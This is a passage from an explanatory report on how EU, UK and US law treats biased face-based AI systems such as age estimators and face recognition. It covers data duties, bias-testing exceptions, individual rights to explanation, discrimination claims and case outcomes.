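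A developer, whom the Act calls a provider, first has to work out how the Act treats the intended use. The Act bans some uses, allows others under strict rules for "high-risk" systems, and places few requirements on the rest.

| Use | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Inferring the emotions of workers, pupils or students | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Inferring the emotions of other people, such as customers | High-risk |
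| Inferring a person's race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation | Banned |
| Inferring a person's health | High-risk |
| Live face recognition by police in public places | Banned, with narrow exceptions that are high-risk |
| Searching a database for a face from a security camera | High-risk |
| Comparing a traveller with the photo in their passport | Neither |
| Estimating age or sex | Neither, on the Commission's reading |

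The ban on inferring race does not cover labelling or filtering a lawfully acquired dataset, so a developer can still sort test photos by race to compare error rates.

The Act also bans building or expanding face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping photos from the internet or security camera footage. Because the ban is aimed at databases for identifying people, it probably doesn't cover photos scraped only to train an age estimator, although data protection law still applies to them.

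The Act's high-risk category excludes one-to-one verification because legislators expected it to have little effect on people's rights. The Commission's draft would also exclude some one-to-many searches, because the category covers only "remote" identification, which happens without the person's active involvement. In one example, visitors to a fenced-off event know that a camera will compare them with a watchlist of terrorism suspects, and they stand in a marked zone facing it. The Commission would not count this as remote. A visitor who resembles someone on the list could then be stopped because of a system whose developer had no duty under the Act's biometrics rules to check for bias.

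That example is hard to reconcile with another in the same draft. If a border gate compares a traveller with their passport and a criminal database, the Commission counts the database comparison as remote identification, although the traveller faces the camera there too. The difference may be that the traveller is taking part only in the passport check.

### Where age and sex estimation fall

Age estimators are biometric categorisation systems, but that alone does not make them high-risk. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers categorisation by "sensitive or protected attributes or characteristics". According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the Commission's draft guidelines exclude age and gender because they are not among the special categories of data in Article 9(1) of the GDPR, which include race, religion, health and sexual orientation. The wording of Annex III could be read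 more broadly to include age checks, since EU equality law protects people from some discrimination by age and sex.

The Act's preamble supports this reading. Recital 54, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, refers specifically to attributes protected under Article 9(1). However, a recital can only help to interpret the Act's binding provisions, and the Commission's guidelines of May 2026 are a draft. The EU's Court of Justice could still give "protected" a wider meaning.

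If the Commission is right, the developer of an ordinary online age check has no duty under the Act to train on representative data or test for bias. The same recital lists age and sex among the traits for which biased results are a particular risk, but it does so to explain why remote identification is high-risk. Defenders of the narrow reading can argue that an adult stopped by an age check usually only needs to show a document. This argument is weaker for adults without documents, and it doesn't address children who pass the check.

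An age estimator can still be high-risk because of its purpose. Annex III separately covers AI that helps public authorities examine asylum applications, which would probably include software that estimates whether an applicant is a child. Calling the estimate "advisory" might not exempt the software. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a preparatory task, but under the Commission's draft, a system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case does not qualify. The Act applies to asylum offices in EU countries but not to the UK Home Office, whose plans for such software were mentioned earlier.

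Developers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies. They must document their reasons and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can fine developers who misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

The duty in Article 50 does cover age checks. Deployers must tell people when a biometric categorisation or emotion recognition system is being used on them, with exceptions for some crime-related uses. This has applied since 2 August 2026, as the law firm Cobalt notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The notice does not have to include error rates.

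### What developers must do about their data

Article 10 of the AI Act sets the rules on data for high-risk systems. Developers must track where the data came from and how annotators labelled it, and state what they assume the data measure. The developer of an emotion classifier, for example, would have to consider whether its labels record feelings or onlookers' impressions. Developers must also look for gaps in the data and for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take suitable measures against them.

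The data must be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors". They must suit the people the system is meant to be used on and take account of the place and setting. A developer who trained a system only on well-lit passport photos would have trouble defending its use on security-camera footage.

"Sufficiently representative" could mean that the data mirror the population, or that they include enough people from each group for the system to work on that group. The second reading makes more sense, because proportional data can leave a small group almost untested. Suppose a developer wants to show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 1% for a group that makes up 2% of users. The developer would need to test about 300 people from the group and find no errors. A proportional sample would need about 15,000 people (300 ÷ 0.02) to include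 that many, but a developer who deliberately recruits more people from the group needs a much smaller sample.

Neither reading requires equal numbers from every group. The experiments with balanced face collections showed that equal numbers don't guarantee equal accuracy. In practice, a developer should be able to say who will use the system and on what cameras, count the people in the training and test data by those same categories, and explain any shortage. That explanation would include records of discarded images.

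Article 15 requires the finished system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout its life, and developers must state that level in the instructions. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe how well the system performs for the specific groups it will be used on. If a system keeps learning after release, its developer must reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later training. Article 72 requires developers to have a plan for monitoring the system after sale.

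For most uses in Annex III, developers assess their own compliance. Developers of biometric systems may do so only if they have fully applied official "harmonised" standards, and otherwise need approval from an independent assessor, called a notified body. Systems that follow these standards are also legally presumed to comply. Only one such standard, on quality management, was available by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that month. Developers therefore must use representative data, but no harmonised standard specifies how many people the data must include.

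### Using data on race to test for bias

A developer can't compare error rates by race without knowing the race of the people in the test. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data about race, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. Age and sex are not on its list, so developers can compare error rates by sex more easily than by race or disability. The rule protects people from misuse of their sensitive data, but it can also prevent anyone from discovering that a system makes more errors for people in their group.

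People can give explicit consent, as those pictured in Sony's FHIBE dataset did, but a developer who already holds a million photos can rarely ask everyone in them. The original AI Act therefore allowed developers of high-risk systems to process special categories of personal data to detect and correct bias. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved this exception from Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk.

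The processing must be strictly necessary, and all of these conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The organisation limits reuse technically and protects the data with state-of-the-art measures, such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation controls and documents that access.
- No other party receives or gets access to the data.
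- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

The first condition should not be hard to meet for many face systems. Geradts's synthetic faces, for instance, exaggerated some differences between groups because the generator had made certain faces too alike. The ban on sharing is harder to work with, because the most credible tests come from someone other than the developer, and a developer relying on this exception can't send an outside laboratory its race-labelled photos. The laboratory would need its own test set or would have to give the developer its test software to run.

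The deletion rule also makes it harder to monitor for drift, which works best if the developer can run every new version on the same labelled photos. A developer might argue for keeping the photos because bias is never fully "corrected" in a system that keeps changing, but the longer it keeps them, the harder it is to describe the collection as exceptional.

The wider exception may be the most useful part of the omnibus for age checks. Developers may now use race data to look for bias in an age check even if it isn't high-risk. But Article 4a expressly creates no duty to look for bias in such cases, so a company can choose not to measure its error rates by race. Only developers of high-risk systems will have to examine their data for bias, under Article 10.

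### What deployers must do

Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the developer's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. They must also monitor how it works and tell the developer about risks. To the extent that they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A police force that feeds blurred pictures into software designed for clear ones could breach this rule even if the developer's training data are excellent.

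Public bodies, and companies that provide public services, must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems. The assessment must cover the groups likely to be affected, the harms they face and the arrangements for human oversight. The omnibus lets them reuse parts of the impact assessment that data protection law already requires.

If a remote identification system identifies someone, the deployer may not act on the result until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU law can waive this rule for police, border and asylum authorities where legislators consider it disproportionate. The waiver could remove the second check in the cases where a false match does the most damage. The experiments on human checking suggest that even two reviewers might not catch most close lookalikes, particularly if the second knew what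 the first had decided.

Police who use remote identification on recorded footage to search for a particular suspect must also request authorisation no later than 48 hours after starting, either from a judicial authority or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and subject to court review. According to the Commission's draft, this rule covers searches to locate a suspect but generally not searches to identify an unknown person. Police can therefore take an unknown burglar's face from security camera footage and search their files for a name without authorisation. Searches of this kind preceded many of the known wrongful arrests in the United States. They are still high-risk, so the rules on data and accuracy will apply, and police may not base a decision with adverse legal effects on the software's output alone. However, an officer might formally meet that last requirement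 just by glancing at the two photos.

### What the omnibus postponed

The duties on high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council delayed them because the standards and the national authorities were not ready. As of December 2026, the main dates are these:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of biometric categorisation, emotion recognition, scraping and live police searches |
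| July 2026 | Wider permission to use sensitive data for bias testing |
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to tell people about emotion recognition and biometric categorisation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the biometric uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk rules for older systems intended for public authorities |

The last row results from an exemption for existing systems. If a developer has lawfully put one unit of a model on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will not apply to further units of that model unless its design changes significantly. The exemption has no end date for sales to private buyers. A company could therefore keep selling an old emotion recognition system to shops for years without showing that its data were representative. The bans still apply to both old and new systems.

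This exemption spares developers the cost of certifying products already in use, but it also discourages them from improving those products, because a redesign that made an old system more accurate for a neglected group could trigger the full set of duties. Much will depend on whether retraining on new photos counts as a significant design change, since retraining is the usual way to correct bias and drift. If it counts, some developers may delay the correction, but if it doesn't, they could replace everything the model has learned and still avoid Article 10.

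### The United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent of Article 10. Its broadest rule for public deployers is the public sector equality duty in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010. Public authorities must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity, taking account of age, disability, race, sex and other protected characteristics. A police force can't leave this duty to its supplier. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had not done enough to check whether its face recognition software was biased.

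The duty concerns how an authority reaches and reviews a decision, not the result. An authority that knows of a gap in error rates, considers it properly and goes ahead for good reasons may have complied. An authority that never asked whether there was a gap has not complied, even if its software treats everyone equally. Authorities must also keep the matter under review, so a police force can't rely indefinitely on a test from before the launch if later evidence shows a problem.

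The duty doesn't apply to private companies unless they carry out public functions, but they still must not discriminate against their customers. A rule that applies to everyone can be illegal if it puts one group at a particular disadvantage and the company can't justify it. Under Ofcom's guidance on online age checks, a "highly effective" method must be technically accurate, robust, reliable and fair. Ofcom expects providers to consider bias but doesn't set a numerical limit on errors.

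The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) treats bias as a matter of fairness under data protection law. In its guidance on AI, it suggests adding or removing examples when groups are unevenly represented, or changing the training process or the finished model when the data reflect past discrimination. It also warns that removing protected characteristics from the inputs is unlikely to be enough, because other inputs can act as proxies for them. Outside law enforcement, the Data Protection Act 2018 lets organisations use data on race, religion, health or sexual orientation to monitor equality of treatment, with safeguards. British developers could therefore legally use such data to test for bias well before the omnibus widened the EU's permission to do so.

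Having these rules does not mean that police forces follow them, and the ICO's 2026 audits found gaps in oversight and training.

On 4 November 2026, the government announced that it would replace the current mix of rules for police with a specific law. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes powers and obligations for police and other public bodies that use face recognition and similar technologies. A new independent body would take over and expand the work of existing overseers, and would have powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. The government also promises measures to make private and police practice more consistent. The consultation that led to the plan covered preventing bias and discrimination, among other topics, according to *Options assessment consultation on a new legal framework*.

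The new body would build on the work of overseers including William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner. In the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he welcomed the plan, particularly the compliance powers, the extension beyond the police, and the promise of codes of practice for both the public and commercial sectors. But he said it lacked detail in key areas. He asked how national technical standards would emerge, who would judge whether a technology works acceptably, how anyone would enforce the rules on companies, and whether the new body would have enough money and expertise.

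Whether the law reduces unequal errors will largely depend on the answers to those questions. A body with the power to enforce standards can do little about a biased algorithm if no standard specifies how to test it or what result is acceptable. The government plans to legislate through a Police Reform Bill. Until Parliament passes it, police must rely on the existing law.

### The United States

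American state laws on biometrics mostly concern consent. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires private companies to give written notice and obtain a written release before they collect a scan of someone's face geometry, and people can sue over violations. These rules can make it expensive to train on scraped photos of Illinois residents, but they do not require the resulting system to be accurate.

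Texas also regulates biometric data, but its AI law, in force since January 2026, exempts data used to develop or train AI from those rules unless the system's purpose is to identify specific individuals. This exemption seems to cover training an age or emotion classifier. The same law bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate illegally, but under the law, unequal effects alone do not prove intent. Biased training data usually cause unequal errors unintentionally, so the ban will seldom apply to the problems described here.

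At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. After Rite Aid's face recognition system produced false matches, the FTC barred the pharmacy chain in 2023 from using the technology for surveillance for five years. It faulted the company for, among other things, failing to test the system's accuracy. The order also required Rite Aid to delete the photos it had collected and any algorithms developed from them, which could otherwise have stayed in use after the photos were deleted.

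A second case concerned training data directly. In December 2024, the FTC accused IntelliVision, a face recognition company, of claiming without adequate evidence that its software had no racial or gender bias. The company had also said it trained on millions of faces, but according to the FTC, the images came from about 100,000 people, and the company had used software to create variants of those images. IntelliVision agreed to stop making such claims without competent testing to support them. The case gives vendors a reason to be truthful about their data, but a vendor that makes no claims about bias faces much less risk from this kind of enforcement.

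In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against policies that affect groups unequally but were not intended to discriminate.

### Why no law sets a maximum gap

Legislators may have good reasons not to set a single numerical limit. A limit suitable for a phone lock would be far too lenient for a search of millions of faces. A limit on the Gini coefficient would have favoured Hzailu's age estimator over much better ones in NIST's test, because it made many errors in every group. A limit on the ratio between the worst and best groups' error rates could fail a system that made almost no errors in one group and slightly more in another. If the tests were small, some systems would also wrongly fail by chance.

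When the law uses words such as "appropriate" and "due regard", a developer can't know in advance whether a gap in error rates between groups is acceptable, and a person harmed by the gap has no figure to cite. A maximum error rate for each group, set separately for each use, would avoid some of the problems with limiting the gap, since making the system worse for the best-served group would not help a developer comply. Regulators would still need to specify the test images, the threshold and the minimum number of people per group. Otherwise, vendors could choose test conditions that favour their systems.

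A website or police force can write such a limit into its contract without waiting for legislation. The contract could say, for example, that no more than 3% of 17-year-olds of either sex and any listed ancestry may pass at the chosen threshold, and require the vendor to show the result again after every update. Large public buyers are in the best position to insist on these terms, since vendors have the most to lose by refusing them.

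## How a misclassified person can challenge the result

When an age check wrongly stops an adult, the error usually comes from the model's training on other people's photos and labels, not from the adult's selfie. Data protection law mostly gives people rights over their own data, so it rarely helps them find the source of such an error. Discrimination law gets them closer to the source because it compares groups, but the developer and the deployer hold most of the evidence.

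### What data protection rights reveal

Suppose software estimates a 26-year-old woman's age as 23, and a website with a threshold of 25 turns her away. Under the GDPR, she can ask the site for a copy of her data, which may include the estimate and the date of the check. If the vendor deletes selfies immediately, as Yoti says it does, the copy may contain little else. It won't include the training photos, because they are other people's personal data.

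If the site stored the estimate, she can ask it to correct her age to 26. The site might answer that 23 is an accurate record of what the software estimated. Even if it changes the record, the model's parameters stay the same, and her next selfie will probably get a similar estimate. If an annotator guessed the age of someone in the training data wrongly, that person can ask the developer to correct the label. But this changes one label among thousands or millions, and few people know they are in a training set.

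She can also object to the processing if the site relies on its own legitimate interests or on a public task. The site must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. A site that checks ages because the law requires it may rely on that legal obligation instead, and then she has no right to object. A successful objection would spare her the face check, but she wouldn't learn why the check failed.

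Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Losing access to one web page may not be significant enough, but losing a job probably is. Buying scores from another company doesn't necessarily exempt a company from the rule. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, a lender refused someone a loan because of a credit score produced by another company. Xenidis (2025) explains in *Legal Protection Against Algorithmic Discrimination in Europe* that the EU's Court of Justice treated the score itself as the automated decision, because the lender relied heavily on it. An age estimate that a website follows automatically could count as an automated decision for the same reason.

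Exceptions apply to decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises or that the person has explicitly consented to. Where the exception rests on a contract or consent, the person can still contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. An employee could then look at the woman's passport and let her in, but the model would keep making the same mistake with other people.

A misclassified person's strongest right is the right to an explanation. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company, rated a woman as too great a risk for a phone contract that cost €10 a month. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union on its ruling in her case, the company had to explain which of her data it had used and how. Telling her how different data would have changed the result could be enough, but simply handing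 over an algorithm would not.

That kind of explanation works better for a credit score, which depends on facts such as an address, than for an estimate made from a face. The website could truthfully tell the woman that she would have passed with an estimate of 25, but that wouldn't help her. A useful explanation might be that few of the training photos showed women like her, but the ruling concerns the use of a person's own data and doesn't clearly require a company to describe anyone else's.

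An expert in the Austrian proceedings wanted the company to disclose a year's worth of scores so that the woman could check her own, according to the full judgment on BAILII, a free legal database. The Court of Justice held that if a company considers such information a trade secret, or says it contains other people's data, the company must give it to the court or regulator, which then decides how much the person may see. A claimant could ask a judge to inspect error rates or training records in this way, though the Court didn't decide whether they form part of the explanation a company must give.

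The AI Act has its own right to an explanation, in Article 86. According to the text reproduced in RGPD's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, the person can ask the deployer what role the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This right also covers decisions that an official makes based on the software's output. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the Commission interprets that category as excluding ordinary age checks. An asylum seeker in the EU whom software had classified as an adult could probably use this right.

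Article 86 doesn't mention training data. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right to an explanation (text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86*). *The Right to Explanation* (2025) calls the article innovative but structurally weak, particularly on enforceability and accountability. Article 86 may be of little use before December 2027 because most rules for high-risk biometric systems don't apply until then.

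### Whether classification gets weaker protection than identification

Bisztray and colleagues base their argument that classification gets weaker protection than identification on two provisions of the GDPR. Article 4(14) covers only data that result from "specific technical processing" and that allow or confirm someone's unique identification. Article 9 prohibits processing biometric data only when the purpose is to identify someone uniquely, and it allows exceptions.

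A classifier assigns people to categories rather than identifying them, so it falls outside the Article 9 rule on biometric data. Its output may not even meet the Article 4(14) definition of biometric data, because many people share an estimated age of 23. Marshalkin's finding that age estimators' embeddings are very poor at identifying people makes this more likely. The company then has to follow only the ordinary rules, as it would for an email address. A site that knows a user by username can read their emotions through a webcam and build a detailed profile of them without triggering the biometric rule.

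Article 22 remains, but Bisztray and colleagues consider it weaker than Article 9, which starts from a prohibition. Under Article 22, a company may be able to justify an automated decision by pointing to a contract, and it isn't obvious how people can exercise their rights. The distinction matters more in the UK because the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 reserves its strictest limits for automated decisions that use special categories of data, such as race or health.

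One reply is that Article 9 protects those special categories however a company obtains them. In 2022, the Court of Justice ruled in a Lithuanian case that publishing the name of an official's partner could disclose the official's sexual orientation, because readers could infer it. In a 2023 case against Meta, it added that Article 9 applies even if the information is incorrect. Software that infers race or illness from a face would therefore probably fall under Article 9 even when it is wrong. Bisztray and colleagues acknowledge this argument but note that nothing in the GDPR's text confirms it or rules it out. The argument doesn't help with age or sex, which are not special categories, and it helps with emotions only if they reveal something like a person's health.

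The AI Act fills another part of the gap because its rules on emotion recognition and categorisation, described in the previous section, apply even when no one is identified. However, it mainly puts duties on companies and gives the person classified few rights.

The gap therefore seems real for age, sex and many uses of emotion recognition. Closing it would help people refuse a classifier, because a company would often need their explicit consent. It would help much less when someone agrees to an age check and gets a wrong answer, because Article 9 controls whether a company may use the data but does not require the model to work equally well for everyone.

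### Direct and indirect discrimination

European law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination, as Kelly-Lyth (2025) explains in *Algorithmic discrimination*. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as sex or race. The claimant doesn't have to prove intent, and the defendant can justify the treatment only in very narrow circumstances. A website that set a higher age threshold for Black users would probably discriminate directly, even if the aim was to correct an error in its age estimates.

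Indirect discrimination means applying an apparently neutral rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage. An age threshold of 25 for everybody is such a rule if the software underestimates one group's ages. Most errors from biased training data are probably indirect discrimination. Biased labels are a harder case because, as Kelly-Lyth suggests, an algorithm could automate somebody's subjective discrimination. If annotators labelled Black faces as angry out of prejudice and a model learned to do the same, a claimant could try to argue that the discrimination is direct.

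A defendant can justify indirect discrimination by showing that the rule serves a legitimate aim and that the means are appropriate and necessary. Keeping children off a pornography site is clearly a legitimate aim. The dispute would be about necessity, such as whether a more accurate model was available or whether the site could have accepted a document instead. Xenidis (2024) notes in lecture slides that purely economic justifications are excluded in principle, so it should not be enough for a site to say that the better model cost more.

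EU law also has gaps. Xenidis points out that EU directives do not cover discrimination by age, disability, religion or sexual orientation in the purchase of goods and services. A shopper could use them to complain that a system works worse for women or for Black people, but would need national law to complain that it works worse for older or disabled people.

### How group statistics shift the burden of proof

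The claimant first establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The defendant must then prove there was no discrimination, or justify the rule. Statistics for a group can create the presumption, which matters because no one can tell from a single wrong answer whether bias or chance caused it.

The statistics say less about one person's case. If an estimator stops 69% of 26-year-olds in one group and 40% of those in the others, as in the example in the section on thresholds, then:

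share of the group's errors due to the gap = (69 − 40) ÷ 69 = 42%

The other 58% of the people it stops would have been stopped anyway, so a woman who had to prove that bias probably caused her own refusal would lose. The share of refusals caused by bias exceeds half only when a group's error rate is more than twice the rate for others. At ten times the rate, the share is 90%.

In the UK, claimants avoid much of this difficulty. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), staff from ethnic minorities passed a promotion test at about 40% of the rate of white staff, and nobody knew why. The Supreme Court held that the claimants did not have to explain the difference, though the employer could still defend itself by showing that a particular candidate failed for an unrelated reason, such as not finishing the test. By the same reasoning, someone blocked by an age check would likewise not have to trace their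 group's higher error rate to the training photos.

Getting the statistics is often the harder part. Xenidis writes that people receive automated decisions in isolation and can't easily compare their results with anyone else's. National experts also told her that courts sometimes demand a lot of evidence before shifting the burden of proof. A proposed EU directive on AI liability, which the Commission withdrew in 2025, would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and presume fault if they refused.

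The table shows what a claimant can realistically obtain.

| Step | Evidence | What it reveals about the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Request to the deployer | The person's score, any stored image and an explanation | Usually nothing |
| Search of public sources | NIST results, academic studies, vendors' white papers | Unequal error rates, for which training data is one possible cause |
| Freedom of information request to a public body | Contracts, impact assessments and tests, though requests may go unanswered | At most, what the vendor told the buyer |
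| Complaint to an equality body | For high-risk systems in the EU, designated bodies can read the developer's technical documentation | Sources, labelling methods and known gaps, though the claimant may not see them |
| Court case | Logs, error rates and expert tests, if the judge orders disclosure | Possibly the data themselves, if the case doesn't settle first |

### Robin Pocornie and the exam software

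Robin Pocornie, a Black master's student at VU Amsterdam, took exams at home in 2020–21 while a program called Proctorio monitored her. The program used face detection, not face recognition or classification. It repeatedly displayed messages that it could not find her face or that the room was too dark, and it sometimes locked her out during an exam.

Pocornie complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. In December 2022, it found for the first time that someone had established a presumption of algorithmic discrimination, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022). She had no way to examine the software, so the Institute let her rely on general research showing that face detection works less well on darker skin. Both sides also agreed that she had had trouble with the software. The university cited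 a study the vendor had commissioned, but the study was secret, and the university's own figures didn't properly compare her with other students.

The university got ten weeks to produce better evidence, and eventually did. DutchNews.nl's *Cheating algorithm did not discriminate against black student* (2023) reports that the Institute concluded in October 2023 that she had not had more problems than other students. Ad Valvas' *VU didn't discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint* says that the university blamed her problems on her poor internet connection and her glasses, among other things. The Institute did find that the university had discriminated in how it handled her complaint, which it left for seven months, and the university apologised.

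Nobody examined Proctorio's training data at either stage. The presumption was based on general research, and records of one student's logins rebutted it. Testing the software on people of different skin tones, with and without glasses, would have produced stronger evidence than the logs, because glasses may cause more problems on some faces than on others. Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* (2022) explains that the Institute's rulings are not binding and that the Institute can't impose fines or award damages.

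### Pa Edrissa Manjang and Uber Eats

Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier in England, had to send selfies to Uber Eats so that Microsoft's face recognition software could confirm that he was the account holder. In 2021, Uber Eats removed him from the platform, citing continued mismatches. He brought a claim for indirect race discrimination, among other things, with support from the Equality and Human Rights Commission and a union. Uber denied that the software was the reason he lost access and said that people review such decisions.

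The case was settled in March 2024 for an undisclosed payment, before a full hearing. Manjang had by then returned to work for Uber Eats. The settlement saved him a long trial, but it meant that no tribunal compared the software's error rates for Black and white couriers or asked whose faces had been used to train it.

### Two challenges to live face recognition in Britain

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police after its cameras probably scanned his face in a Cardiff shopping street and at a protest. The software never misidentified him. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour on three points: the rules gave officers too much freedom to choose where to use the cameras and whom to put on the watchlist, the data protection assessment was deficient, and the force had breached the public sector equality duty.

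Training data came up directly in the last of these. Bridges's expert, the computer scientist Anil Jain, said he could not tell whether the software was biased without access to its training data, which the manufacturer treated as commercially confidential. The court did not find that the software was biased, but it did not accept the manufacturer's secrecy as an excuse for the police failing to check. The Dutch Institute was less strict, accepting that a university under pressure from the pandemic had relied on the vendor's assurances. Bridges won a declaration that the police's use of the software had been unlawful, and they later resumed it under new rules.

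In February 2024, the Metropolitan Police's cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, with a picture of his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers questioned him and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, asked the High Court to rule that the force's policy gave officers too much discretion.

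The court dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. According to the High Court of Justice's summary of the judgment, *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the September 2024 policy set clear limits on where the police could use the cameras and whom they could look for, which the South Wales rules had lacked. The judges refused to admit an expert's reports on the reach and effectiveness of the cameras because they were not relevant to whether the policy was lawful.

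The court said very little about bias in its judgment. Thompson and Carlo did not rely on the equality duty, and the court described the risk of race discrimination as "no more than faintly asserted", according to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*. Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. Thompson's experience would also have been weak evidence of biased training data, because brothers often look alike and even a well-trained network might confuse them.

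The police still paid Thompson a settlement on a separate claim for damages, according to Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight support the appeal*. The group also says his challenge led the force to review its earlier policy and remove broad categories of people, such as associates of suspects, from its watchlists. Thompson planned to appeal.

### Robert Williams and the US regulator

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his family on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. A face search had matched blurry security footage with his old driving licence photo, and a security contractor who had seen only the footage then picked him out of a line-up. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody and sued the city, arguing that police had arrested him without good reason.

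Detroit settled with Williams in June 2024 for $300,000. It agreed that police would no longer arrest people solely because of a face search or a line-up that followed directly from one. It also agreed to review earlier cases in which a search had led to an arrest warrant, and to teach officers that the technology misidentifies people of colour more often. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. These are substantial protections against a false match, but they do not change the software or its training data.

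A regulator can act without a claimant, as the Federal Trade Commission did in the Rite Aid and IntelliVision cases described in the previous section. The Rite Aid order gave no compensation to shoppers whom staff had wrongly accused. If the company uses facial recognition again after its five-year ban, though, it must tell people when it adds them to a database and answer their complaints. Of these cases, only IntelliVision's included an accusation about the composition of the training data. Even there, the order restricts only the company's claims and doesn't require it to collect more faces or retrain the model.

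### What each remedy changes

| Remedy | Example | Effect on the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Manjang, Thompson and Williams | None, though the cost may encourage a deployer to demand a better model |
| Changed procedures | Detroit's limits on arrests; the Met's narrower watchlists | None |
| Ban on use | Rite Aid's five years | None, and the vendor can sell the same model to others |
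| Limits on advertising | IntelliVision | Indirect, since the company needs tests to support its claims |
| Deletion of models | Everalbum | Direct, but without requiring a better replacement |

How much compensation people get depends on the harm, and many misclassified people suffer little more than embarrassment and delay. Whether they can claim at all in the UK may depend on *Michael Farley and 431 others (Respondents) v Paymaster (1836) Limited* (2026), a UK Supreme Court case about misaddressed pension statements. The question is whether data protection claims must reach a threshold of seriousness, and judgment was still pending in October 2026. If the court sets a high threshold, most people wrongly stopped by an age check would get nothing.

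A complaint can sometimes change how an organisation uses a classifier faster than a lawsuit can. Sainsbury's, a British supermarket chain, suspended face recognition at a London store after staff wrongly accused a customer of shoplifting, according to International Business Times UK's *Sainsbury's Facial Recognition Failure* (2026). The article also raises the possibility of human error, and the suspension doesn't show whether the software was at fault.

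Deleting a model is the remedy that addresses the earliest stage, its training. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete face recognition models that it had trained on users' photos without proper consent. Companies resist such orders because their business can depend on the data. Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that Clearview AI, which sells searches of photos scraped from the web, is contesting a UK fine and says that an order to delete data could end its business.

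Regulators have ordered deletion because a company obtained or used photos improperly, not because the photos showed too few people from some group. A developer with a lawful but badly skewed collection is therefore unlikely to face this remedy, and deleting photos could leave the next model with even fewer examples of a small group. A misclassified person would gain more from an order to retrain the model and test it again on people like them, but none of the cases above produced such an order. For high-risk systems, the AI Act will let national authorities demand corrective action, which could include retraining, but Xenidis notes that the authorities will not have to investigate individual complaints.
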